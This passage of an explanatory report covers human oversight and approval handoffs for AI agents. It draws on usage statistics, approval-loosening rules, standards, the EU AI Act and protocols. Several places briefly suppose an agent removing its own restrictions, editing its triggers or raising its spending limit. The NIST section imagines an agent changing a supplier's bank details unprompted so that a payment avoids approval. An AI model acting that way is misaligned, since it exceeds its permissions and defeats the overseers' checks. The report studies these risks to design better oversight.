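When the agent switches from asking to playing, the human's behaviour stays the same, so any gain for the agent is a gain in Φ. The human receives that gain too, plus any change in her separate term. The other assumption, which Overman and Bayati call "ask-burden", is that this term doesn't fall when the agent asks less, so a switch that benefits the agent can't leave the human worse off.

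The guarantee rests mostly on its assumptions. The ask-burden assumption would fail if the manager benefited from requests in some way that Φ leaves out, for example by staying in practice at spotting forgeries. The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. But then whatever benefits the agent benefits the human by definition. Someone also has to specify which actions are unsafe in every situation, which is as hard as writing good triggers.

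With the shared reward, Overman and Bayati also prove that if any combination of behaviours is perfectly safe, there is a safe combination that needs the least oversight, and neither side can reduce the cost further on its own without giving up safety. If the two rewards differ slightly, the protection weakens quickly. Suppose each side's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. Then the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent gains by asking less. With γ at 0.99, a difference of $1 per step allows a loss of up to $400.

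Overman and Bayati tested the approach on 144 scenarios adapted from ToolEmu, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. They trained two versions of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent's control layer and one as the human. After training on 114 scenarios, the agent asked in 99.4 per cent of risky situations and 3.9 per cent of safe ones, averaged over ten training runs, though in one run it asked in 19.3 per cent of safe situations.

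That is far better than agents did in Trinh and colleagues' tests of asking, but the task here was easier. Scenarios averaged two or three decision points, and asking always led to a safe result if the "human" chose to oversee, which sets *d* to 1 in the earlier formula. The experiment shows that a model can learn when to ask, provided its designers already know where the risks are. It did not measure how well people would respond, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work.

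### How much autonomy people give agents

Claude Code users rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which used data from late 2025 and early 2026, found that the share of sessions in which people approved everything automatically roughly doubled by their 750th session, to over 40 per cent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cut-off for the longest 0.1 per cent of uninterrupted stretches of work also rose, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while a typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

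More autonomy can coincide with better work. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The models and the product also changed, so fewer interventions may not have caused the improvement.

The agent stops too, and on complex tasks it asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. These are the most common reasons:

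| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
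| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

Only about one in nine stops was to get approval, so the total number of stops is a poor measure of how well an agent handles dangerous actions. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, 73 per cent appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. If those agents had asked only before irreversible actions, they would have made about eight requests per 1,000 calls, which a person could read carefully. But the researchers used Claude to classify the calls, and it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. They also looked at each call in isolation, so a reversible step that prepared an irreversible one could have counted as harmless.

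Humans were involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. This may be because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. People may therefore supervise least closely where errors are hardest to spot.

By August 2026 many users had stopped approving individual actions. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. Actions that no person approved therefore often got no review at all, and Anthropic's automated reviewer looks better compared with no review than with an attentive human.

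Approval steps were much rarer in the 6,003 public templates that Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*. The templates were for n8n, a platform for building automations by connecting blocks. In 68.3 per cent of them, a language model's output could reach an external action, such as sending an email, with no detected human step in between. Only 2.8 per cent had a human step before an external action.

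The 2.8 per cent is compatible with Anthropic's 73 per cent because it counts only approval steps built into a design, while Anthropic's figure counts almost any human involvement, including someone directing the agent in conversation. The 2.8 per cent could overstate protection, because it includes templates with one human step even if their other routes had none. It could also be too low, because the search covered only explicit signs of approval. Many templates are demonstrations, and a business that adopts one may add its own checks.

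One of the templates tracks invoices. A language model extracts the details from a scanned invoice, and ordinary code repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the result with a database. Ambiguous cases go to a person, who can record the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archive it. Tang and colleagues point out that these checks don't establish whether the extracted details are correct. The checks also might not stop a forgery, because a clearly printed invoice with a new account number might not look ambiguous.

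### Loosening approval as an agent proves reliable

A good record is a reason to ask less, because it lowers the estimate of *p*. How long the record must be depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose the manager reviews *n* payments and finds nothing wrong. If the true error rate were *p* and she caught a share *d* of errors, the chance of such a clean record would be

(1 − *d* · *p*)ⁿ.

The company could stop asking once this chance falls below 5 per cent for the error rate at which asking breaks even. With the earlier costs and a manager who catches 70 per cent of errors, it would need these records:

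| Loss from one error | Error rate at which asking breaks even | Clean reviews needed |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 in 9 | About 40 |
| $5,000 | 1 in 88 | About 370 |
| $48,000 | 1 in 840 | About 3,600 |
| $1 million | 1 in 17,500 | About 75,000 |

A company can therefore gather enough evidence within weeks to let an agent pay small bills on its own, but it may never have enough cases to justify the same freedom for its largest payments. The agent's record on small bills can't justify that freedom either, because hundreds of correctly paid stationery bills are weak evidence that it will handle a $1 million transfer correctly.

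The calculation assumes that future errors will resemble past ones and happen independently. Forgers can violate both assumptions by waiting until a company relaxes its checks, then sending several invoices at once. Average losses can also mislead when one failure would bankrupt the company, because the company could not recover through savings on other reviews.

A record also applies only to the system it was collected from. A new model may be better on average but worse at stopping, as Liu and colleagues found for some model families. New instructions or tools can change the agent's behaviour too, so the company should start a new record after any of these changes.

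Longer tasks cause a similar problem. If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong, a task with 10 steps fails about 1 per cent of the time and one with 500 steps fails about 39 per cent of the time. An agent with an excellent record on single invoices might still get a month's accounts wrong. The company should judge the agent on tasks as long as the ones it will do.

When the company stops reviewing payments, it also stops learning about errors. A rule for loosening approval could therefore keep some random reviews:

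```
FOR      payments up to $5,000 to an account a person has verified
START    ask about every payment
LOOSEN   after 370 reviews in a row with no error found,
         ask about one payment in 20, chosen at random
TIGHTEN  return to START if anyone finds an error, or if the model,
         its instructions or its tools change
```

The random reviews would give the manager some practice, but they would be slow to reveal a decline in accuracy. She would see one payment in 20 and catch 70 per cent of the errors among those. If the error rate jumped to 10 per cent, about 290 payments would go through, on average, before she caught an error. The rule therefore tightens after a change to the system, without waiting for an error.

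Approval requirements can also tighten during a task. Claude Code returns to manual approval if its automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress. A run of blocked actions suggests that the agent has misunderstood something, even if its earlier record was good.

### Should humans always keep control?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) would oppose full autonomy even for an agent with a good record. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. They argue that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that such an agent could override human control entirely. Actions that seem safe individually might also combine to cause harm, and people tend to trust a system that is usually right even when it is wrong.

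One historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations. People then compared different warning systems and discovered the error.

Deciding by formula has a serious problem because it requires an estimate of the loss and a list of actions that might need approval. An agent that can write any program can take actions that nobody listed. If it can also remove its own restrictions, a single error could make later errors impossible to stop, and a record of successful payments doesn't show how likely that is. Keeping a human in control protects against mistakes in the estimates.

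Mitchell and colleagues reached their conclusion by sorting claims about agents under 14 values, such as privacy and safety, and considering how more autonomy would affect each. They didn't measure how often agents cause harm. They find no clear benefit from full autonomy, but their analysis suggests that efficiency and usefulness can increase with autonomy if a system is accurate. They also discuss the view that highly capable autonomous AI could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They respond that people should keep some control over even the most capable systems.

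*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) makes a more limited objection, that full autonomy is premature. That objection could eventually stop applying as agents improve, but Mitchell and colleagues think humans should always retain some control, however capable agents become.

The main reply is that people can keep control without approving every action. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's researchers argue that requiring such approval would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. They think it matters more whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when needed. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer restrictions, but the evidence on inattentive reviewers supports the argument. The 1980 alarm fits it too, since people prevented a disaster by checking independent evidence at a critical moment rather than by approving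 every step the computers took.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Mitchell and colleagues favour semi-autonomous systems with reliable overrides and clear boundaries, and don't ask for approval of every action. The two sides still disagree about whether being able to watch an agent and interrupt it gives people enough control. It probably does when an agent writes code in a sandbox and someone tests the result before using it, but it doesn't when money leaves the account before anyone could react. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that software is unusually easy to test, and that checking an agent's work in fields such as finance may take much more effort.

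A person should keep control of some decisions however good the invoice agent's record becomes. The agent might earn permission to pay verified suppliers without approval, but it shouldn't be able to verify an account, raise its own spending limit or edit its triggers. A mistake in any of these could remove the check on every later payment, putting all the money the agent can reach at risk.

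## What do standards and laws already require?

For now, whether a person keeps those decisions is mostly up to the company that runs the agent. Governments and standards bodies have published a lot about human control of AI, but most of it is voluntary. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which probably doesn't cover an agent that pays suppliers.

### ISO/IEC TS 8200: how control changes hands

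ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published technical specification 8200 on the controllability of AI systems in April 2024. According to the ISO/IEC abstract, it covers observing and changing a system's state, the process and cost of transferring control, reacting to uncertainty during a transfer, and checking that control works. The specification is voluntary and meant for any organisation that develops or uses AI.

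The 2023 draft, which gives more of the reasoning, takes its definition of control from engineering, where control means monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output and correcting any difference. The draft has separate clauses for the transfer, engagement and disengagement of control. A controller engages when it takes up control and disengages when it gives it up. The order matters in a takeover. If the accounts manager engages before the agent has disengaged, both of them might pay the $48,000 invoice. If the agent disengages first and the manager never opens the case, nobody is handling the invoice.

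The introduction to the ISO/IEC draft notes that both sides can be uncertain during a transfer. The manager may not know whether the agent has already sent the money, and the agent may have no confirmation that she has accepted the case. The draft recommends designing the transfer carefully to remove or reduce this uncertainty.

The draft separates the cost of exercising control from the cost of transferring it, and has a clause on estimating each. Ideally, a transfer stays within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, and interrupts both sides as little as possible. "Reasonable" could mean ten seconds for a car and four hours for an invoice, so a company still has to set the time limit.

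Organisations are also supposed to test whether control works. The draft's contents include functional and non-functional tests, validation after the fact, and example forms for recording the results. For the invoice agent, a functional test might check that a takeover stops the agent from paying, and a non-functional test might measure how long that takes when 200 requests are waiting.

The ISO/IEC wording on transferring control became weaker between the original proposal and the 2023 draft. Standards use "should" for recommendations and "can" for possibilities. Under the proposal, organisations "should" consider the exact points at which control has to be transferable, and a transfer "should be easily executable". In the draft, those points "can be considered" during design, and the transfer only "ideally" stays within limits.

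The draft allows a controller to be "a human or another external agent", so another AI model that took over from the invoice agent could count as one. A company that promises its customers it will follow TS 8200 is therefore not promising that a person will be in charge.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 does require people. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and says that people must be able to oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

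- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The duties fall on companies rather than on the overseer personally. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) explains that the provider, which supplies the system, has design and information duties, while the deployer, which uses it, has operational duties. The provider must either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company that builds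 a high-risk agent for its own use can have both sets of duties.

National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI used as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The second is AI used for purposes on a list of sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Paying a company's suppliers is not on the list, so Article 14 would probably not apply to the invoice agent, even for a $1 million payment. It would apply to an agent that screens job applicants.

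Adding an approval step doesn't necessarily take a system out of the high-risk category. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidance, the classification depends on how much the system actually influences employment decisions. If an agent ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter approves its rejections without reading them, the agent heavily influences the decision even though the recruiter formally makes it.

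Article 14 leaves much of the handoff open, with no general list of situations in which a system must ask a person. The recruitment agent could therefore probably send rejections on its own if an overseer could monitor, stop and reverse them, though other laws might forbid this. The clearest exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. There, a match works like a fixed trigger with two recipients, because two people must separately confirm it before anybody acts on it. This rule has some exceptions for the police and border authorities.

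Article 14 also does not specify how quickly an overseer must answer or what happens if nobody does. An overseer who stops the recruitment agent must leave it in a safe state. But if the agent stops itself to ask a question at 4:30 on a Friday, the company has to decide what happens to the applicants until Monday.

Article 12 separately requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and deployers must generally keep the logs for at least six months. But neither article specifies what a handoff record should contain or generally requires the log to include an overseer's reasons. A log could therefore show that a recruiter clicked "approve" but not what was on the screen.

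These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the National Law Review, the amendment left the core requirements unchanged.

### The European standard on human oversight

The EU relies on technical standards to fill in such details. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. This is called a "presumption of conformity". Companies may comply in another way, but they then have to show that they meet the requirements.

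The standard meant for Article 14, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project page from Germany's standards body, it covers human oversight in any sector and is written mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. DIN's consultation in Germany ran until 7 October 2026.

The draft's DIN table of contents suggests that it would address several of the questions Article 14 leaves open. It has sections on:

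- how much time an overseer has to react, and what to do if human intervention in real time isn't technically feasible
- three kinds of measure: reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously
- overload and conflict
- testing for automation bias
- functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing output, and for moving the system to a safe state

The section on testing for automation bias could matter most in practice. Anthropic's testers had a working refuse button, but 86 per cent of them still approved a dangerous command. That system would have met a standard that required only the button.

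A companion draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (CEN and CENELEC, 2026), covers logging. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible for both drafts, normally hold a formal vote after consultation. Under a temporary measure to speed up AI standards (CEN and CENELEC, 2025), they skip the vote and publish if the consultation is positive, and leave the comments for the next version. If the measure covers human oversight, a flaw reported in October could still appear in the first published edition.

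A published standard gives a presumption of conformity only once its reference appears in the Official Journal. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that EN 18286 was the first standard for the AI Act to reach that stage. It covers quality management under Article 17, so following it creates no presumption of conformity with Article 14. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the development of standards for the AI Act more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

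ISO/IEC is also drafting international guidance on human oversight, *Information technology* (2025), numbered 42105. Such guidance can help a company design its oversight, but by itself it has no legal effect under the AI Act.

### Does HEM supply what Article 14 needs?

Sato presents HEM as a technical specification for the human oversight that Article 14 requires. It specifies much that Article 14 leaves open, including ten classes of trigger, a minimum time limit and a choice of fallbacks. A provider of a recruitment agent could use these to show how a request reaches an overseer and what happens if she is away.

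HEM does less well on the abilities that Article 14 lists. Its decisions respond to a request, but Article 14 requires that an overseer also be able to step in when no trigger has fired. Somebody can suspend the agent's wider assignment, but this ends the whole session just to stop one bad rejection. HEM also has no decision for reversing an action the agent has already taken, unless the company defines the reversal as a new action.

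HEM may also fail the requirement to halt in a safe state, because blocking every change could leave a database migration half finished. It does little to help an overseer understand the system's limits, since each request concerns a single case. The rule in version 05 that stops tired people from approving is at least relevant to automation bias.

HEM runs a second policy check after the overseer approves an action, and won't carry out the action if the company's policy forbids it. This limit on her authority probably doesn't conflict with Article 14. The article is concerned with her ability to reject the system's output or stop it, and the second check can only prevent actions.

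HEM could be part of how a provider complies with Article 14, but the provider would also need other measures. Using HEM gives no presumption of conformity, because it is an individual's Internet-Draft and not a standard referenced in the Official Journal. A provider that relied on it would have to show, with its own evidence, that people can oversee the system effectively.

### NIST's work on agents

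The United States has taken a voluntary approach. In February 2026 NIST, the federal standards agency, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* promised guidelines and other results in the following months, and asked for comments on agent security and on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are authorised to do. The announcement included no rules for handoffs, but these questions bear on them, since a bank can't ask a person to confirm an agent's payment unless it recognises the agent.

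The announcement of the Initiative points to voluntary guidelines more than to a compliance obligation, though some commentary makes it sound more forceful. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* says the Initiative turns the risks of agents into a compliance obligation, but also describes the expected result as voluntary guidelines that may become common practice.

The most relevant later document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (US NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. It says the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Under two of the practices, developers should shut down undesired activity, and they should verify and strengthen containment before letting the agent continue. The second is stricter than checking that an invoice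 is still unpaid, because it involves checking whether the agent can get out again.

The document defines a "control incident" as a significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's rules or safeguards, including those that ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a forged email tricks the invoice agent into changing a supplier's bank details, the change seems to fall outside the definition because the forger directed it. If the agent changes the details unprompted so that the payment no longer needs approval, that could fall within it. A company needs to handle both cases, and the first is probably more common in an accounts department.

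In November NIST also published a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and ways to reduce the damage, open for comment until 18 December 2026. NIST intends the terminology to inform later standards and guides (NIST, 2026). The terminology could help a company describe the forged email consistently, but classifying attacks doesn't determine who should approve the payment.

### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

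Singapore has published more direct advice about approval in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched on 22 January 2026. *Singapore's Framework For Agentic AI Systems* (Kok, 2026) lists the framework's four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly.

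The framework is a guide, although Kok writes of measures that organisations "must" implement. Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world’s first governance framework for agentic AI* (2026) reports that IMDA calls it a "living document" and has asked companies for feedback and case studies. Existing laws still apply to companies that use agents. When reporters asked who would be liable for an agent's mistake, the minister responsible said it was too early to determine how to assign liability for the agent itself, but that consumer protection law applied however a company provides its service (The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*).

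Under the framework, organisations should define checkpoints that need human approval, of four kinds: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour, and boundaries that users set. The $48,000 invoice could qualify under all four, because the payment is large and hard to reverse, the bank account is unusual, and the company has its own $5,000 limit. Taken literally, "irreversible actions" would also cover nearly every routine payment.

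On 14 October 2026, Singapore's IMDA announced a guide to testing agents and an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). Singapore's new toolkit checks which tools an agent used, what data it accessed and what decisions it made (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, 2026). Accreditation could make claims about an agent's handoffs easier to trust if the tests include cases in which the agent should stop. In November, a minister told Parliament that the government was working with industry, regulators and other countries on further safeguards and standards (AsiaOne, *'Who answers for AI agents?'*, 2026).

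### The Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a separate document with a similar name. It came out of a scientific meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026. Its more than 100 contributors come from 13 countries and include people from AI companies, universities and governments. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published it in July with a companion report that sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

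Principle 10, on human oversight, is based on the view that people can't approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them. People should instead make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Oversight methods include approval requests, live monitoring, batch reviews of actions, and AI assistance. An agent can earn more freedom by proving reliable.

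Under the principle, developers of agents should build the interfaces for oversight and the mechanisms that make an agent pause and ask. Deployers should choose oversight methods that match the risk of each action. If an agent delegates to others, the operator of the software that coordinates them should keep oversight coherent along the whole chain. In the invoice example, the agent's developer would supply the hold and the approval screen, and the company would decide that payments above $5,000 to changed accounts need approval.

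The division is less convincing for decisions about relaxing approval. Under Principle 10, developers should use data on the agent's performance to determine when a company can require approval less often. But that data may come from thousands of other businesses, and only the company knows how the agent does on its own invoices and what a mistake would cost. It would make more sense for the developer to supply the data and the company to decide.

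Principle 8, on interrupting agents, makes developers responsible for building a shutdown mechanism that works outside the agent's own reasoning. It also makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for undoing the agent's effects where necessary. If someone halts the invoice agent halfway through a batch, there is at least a named party responsible for dealing with the payments already sent.

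Bengio and colleagues support Principle 10 with examples from products. Amazon's agent service distinguishes between asking a person to confirm an action and returning control to the person, who can then change the action's details. LangChain, the toolkit on which AgentSpec was built, lets a person approve, edit or reject a tool call. Bengio and colleagues draw a common pattern from such cases, in which an agent pauses before a consequential action, gives a person structured information, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. This pattern is close to a short handoff specification, but it has no time limit or fallback. The examples show that companies have made similar choices, but they do not show that the choices work. Bengio and colleagues report that approval fatigue is already weakening this kind of control.

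The Consensus has no legal authority. It describes itself as a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document", and the companion report's findings as exploratory. Principle 10 would become binding if a regulator adopted it in a rule or a customer included it in a contract.

### What each instrument settles

Of the legally binding instruments, only UN Regulation No. 157 sets both a time limit for a person to respond and a fallback. It covers a single task, keeping a car in its lane. The rules for software agents are either general or voluntary.

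| Instrument | Legal force | Fixes | Recommends | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 (details from the 2023 draft) | Voluntary | A shared framework for transferring control | Planning the transfer, keeping it within reasonable time, and testing it | Recipient; the actual triggers and time limits; the details of the other parts |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Permitted decisions; a way to stop the system; a competent recipient; an automatic log | – | Trigger, except for remote biometric identification; handoff record; time limit and fallback; resumption |
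| prEN 18229-3 | Draft, with no legal effect yet | Nothing yet | Its headings cover alerts, reaction time, the overseer's decisions and safe states | Everything, until publication |
| HEM | None; an individual's proposal | Classes of trigger; pause; form of the request; permitted decisions; types of fallback; the check before resumption | – | The company's own triggers, recipients and time limits; the log, which a companion draft covers |
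| NIST, NSA and CISA's key practices | Voluntary | Nothing | Shutdown; keeping evidence; checks before resumption | Recipient; handoff record; permitted decisions; time limit and fallback |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | Nothing | Four kinds of trigger; human accountability | Exact thresholds and time limits |
| Singapore Consensus, Principle 10 | None | Nothing | Trigger; pause; handoff record; permitted decisions; resumption after a recorded decision | Recipient; time limit and fallback |
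| A2A | None; an open protocol | Pause and resumption, as task states | – | The other six parts |
| MCP | None; an open protocol | Pause and resumption, as a repeated tool call | – | The other six parts, apart from the format of questions and answers |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Binding for approving car models in countries that apply it | Trigger; recipient (the driver); takeover as the decision; time limit and fallback; resumption by the driver; log | – | Handoff record, beyond warnings and system status; there is no pause, because the car keeps driving |

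## Should handoff rules be fixed by a standard or left to implementers?

Most existing standards leave the time limit, the recipient or the fallback to whoever runs the agent. This may be a gap to fill, or it may be the right choice, because a four-hour limit that suits a $48,000 invoice would be useless for an agent that blocks attacks on a computer network. Whether a standard should fix the rules depends on which part of the handoff they cover and whether the handoff stays inside one company.

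### Four positions

Sato comes closest to wanting a standard for the whole procedure. HEM defines classes of trigger, the pause, the overseer's decisions, the types of fallback and the order of events in the log. The best argument for this is that the parts depend on one another. A company can have an excellent trigger and still lose $48,000 because its runtime doesn't hold the payment, or approves it automatically when nobody answers. With one published procedure, many people can look for such mistakes before anyone loses money. Sato also insists that no agent can opt out of HEM and no application can suppress it. A company that uses HEM still writes its own approval policies and chooses its own fallbacks, but it must do so in advance.

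Shahid and colleagues want to standardise only messages and records. Their protocol, CHAP, covers events that many kinds of work share, such as an approval or an abstention. A hospital and a foundry, for example, could use the same definition of "approved" while having different rules about what needs approval. Each company works out what an agent's confidence scores mean, and companies and regulators determine whether the records satisfy a particular law. They argue that a protocol for every kind of collaborative work would end up bloated, specific to one sector, or both.

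A third position is to set the required outcomes and leave the means open. A regulator could require that a company's handoffs stop at least 80 per cent of planted forgeries and delay no genuine payment by more than a day. The company could then use approval requests, a second signature at the bank, or a new method. This approach would penalise a company whose staff approve requests without reading them, whereas a rule about procedure might not. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes part of the way by listing what overseers must be able to do and mostly leaving open how, but an overseer who is able to refuse a request may never do so.

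The remaining option is to write detailed rules for each sector. UN Regulation No. 157 can normally allow drivers ten seconds to take over because cars on a motorway all face much the same danger. In online shopping, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a voluntary common format for agents that buy things. Under UCP's *Checkout Capability* (2026), the shop sets the status of each checkout, and "requires escalation" means the buyer must take over through a link. According to UCP's *Schema Reference*, the shop must then provide that link, and a checkout expires after six hours by default. UCP can be this specific because every checkout is meant to end in a purchase.

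Even detailed sector rules leave some things open. In *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*, a developer on Shopify's forum describes a checkout that passed every format check but came back marked as requiring the buyer's review. The message included an instruction to finish on the shop's website but no reason why this checkout needed a person, so the developer had to ask for help.

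### Asking for a missing approval

Schrock (2026) makes a more specific complaint about local rules in *An Authorization Evidence Challenge for High-Risk Agent Actions*, an Internet-Draft from July. When a service rejects an agent's action because an approval is missing or too old, no standard message specifies which approval the agent needs or how to retry, so each deployment builds its own procedure. Schrock claims that production deployments spend most of their integration effort on this.

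The proposed message is called a challenge. If the invoice agent asked its bank to pay the new account, the exchange would work like this:

1. The bank computes a fingerprint of the payment from its own record of what it is about to do, not from anything the agent sends as evidence.
2. It returns a challenge containing the fingerprint, a list of the missing evidence, an expiry time and a number that works only once. The list might include a human approval less than five minutes old.
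3. The agent obtains the evidence. The challenge can suggest where to look, and CHEQ is one way to get a person's approval.
4. The agent presents the evidence. The bank checks the expiry time, the single-use number and whether the evidence covers the same payment, and only then applies its own policy.
5. If something is still missing or out of date, the bank sends a new challenge for the same payment that lists only what remains.

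Even when the evidence is complete, the bank can refuse for other reasons, such as a limit or a sanctions list.

Schrock standardises the question but lets the bank decide what evidence it needs and how recent that evidence must be. The draft recommends short expiry times for irreversible actions, which could discourage careful review. If the challenge expires while the accounts manager is still trying to reach the supplier, the agent has to start again with a new one, and the manager may be tempted to skip the call next time.

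Schrock offers no survey to support the claim about wasted effort. Schrock also works for EMILIA Protocol, whose evidence format is the only one the first version defines. A published implementation has tests for expired challenges, reused numbers and swapped actions. These tests are evidence that the software can work, but they don't show that banks would adopt it.

### Two firms and one order

Common messages matter most when a handoff crosses from one company to another. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, an Internet-Draft from August (Reece, 2026), describes agents that act for people across organisational boundaries. Reece argues that existing authorisation methods assume a single organisation's systems and only a few steps of delegation.

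Suppose the company has ordered 400 custom castings from Harlow Castings. Its purchasing agent asks Harlow's sales agent to change the order to 800 castings of a revised design, for an extra $40,000. Harlow couldn't sell these castings to anyone else, so its agent seeks confirmation from a person at the buyer. Harlow's agent can't contact that person, so it pauses the task in A2A and sends the question back to the buyer's agent.

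The two firms may disagree about what is paused. A2A can interrupt the task, but the task is only a conversation about the order. Harlow might put the change on hold and spend the weekend making 400 castings of the old design, while the buyer assumes all production has stopped.

Cancelling is no clearer. Model Context Protocol specifies that, in its Tasks extension, a server must acknowledge a request to cancel but need not stop the work. If Harlow's system worked the same way, the buyer's manager could cancel the change, see an acknowledgement and still receive the castings.

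The pause may not reach a person. A2A's "authorization required" state covers both a missing credential and a destructive action that needs a human, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). But Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines the same state to mean that authentication is required. Harlow's agent might use it to ask for a manager's approval, and the buyer's software might treat it as a login request, send a stored credential and continue. Each firm would have followed its own documentation, and nobody would have seen the $40,000 change.

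The firms may also differ on who can approve. Say the buyer's rules require the purchasing manager to approve anything above $5,000, but Harlow accepts any reply from the buyer's agent. That reply needn't come from a person. According to AG2's *Advanced*, a client-side function supplies it in AG2, a toolkit for building agents, as in MCP. Harlow could then make the castings without any person's approval, and the buyer might refuse to pay for them.

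A2A can't settle that dispute because it doesn't standardise approvals. The Agentic AI Foundation describes it as standardising tasks, messages, task outputs and descriptions of agents. AGNTCY points out that A2A doesn't define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it.

*A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation* (Rampalli, 2026) compares two kinds of evidence that could help Harlow: a chain that records each delegation, and a record of the named human who authorised the action. An unbroken chain could show that the purchasing agent works for the buyer, but Harlow needs the record of the named human to show that a person considered this change.

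HEM provides some of this evidence within one organisation. Since version 06, anyone relying on an approval as evidence for a specific action must check two signatures together: the overseer's signature on her decision and the runtime's signature on the request she was answering. The draft doesn't specify how another company would receive or check these signatures, or whether Harlow's runtime would have to treat an action as high-stakes because the buyer's runtime does.

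Finally, suppose the firms agree on everything except the time limit. Harlow's agent asks for approval at 4:30 on a Friday afternoon and allows six hours. The buyer gives its manager four working hours, which run until 12:30 on Monday if the office is open from nine to five. She approves at ten on Monday, within her limit, but Harlow's limit ran out at 10:30 on Friday night, so Harlow keeps the old order. If the buyer's agent treats her approval as final, the buyer plans for 800 castings and receives 400.

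The firms don't need identical rules to avoid this. They need a request that states which rules apply:

```
CHANGE       Order 5612: from 400 castings to 800 of the revised
             design, adding $40,000
UNTIL THEN   Harlow makes no castings for this order
APPROVER     A person whom the buyer has authorised to spend $40,000
PROOF        A signed approval of exactly this change
ANSWER BY    Monday 14:00, UK time
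NO ANSWER    The change lapses, work resumes on the original 400,
             and Harlow tells both agents
```

The buyer's software can compare Harlow's deadline with the manager's working hours as soon as the request arrives, and ask for more time if the manager won't be at work before then. A different foundry might allow a week or keep production running. Two firms could put such terms in a contract without a standard, but a company with 200 suppliers might then have to negotiate 200 versions.

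### Comparable records and pressure to cut corners

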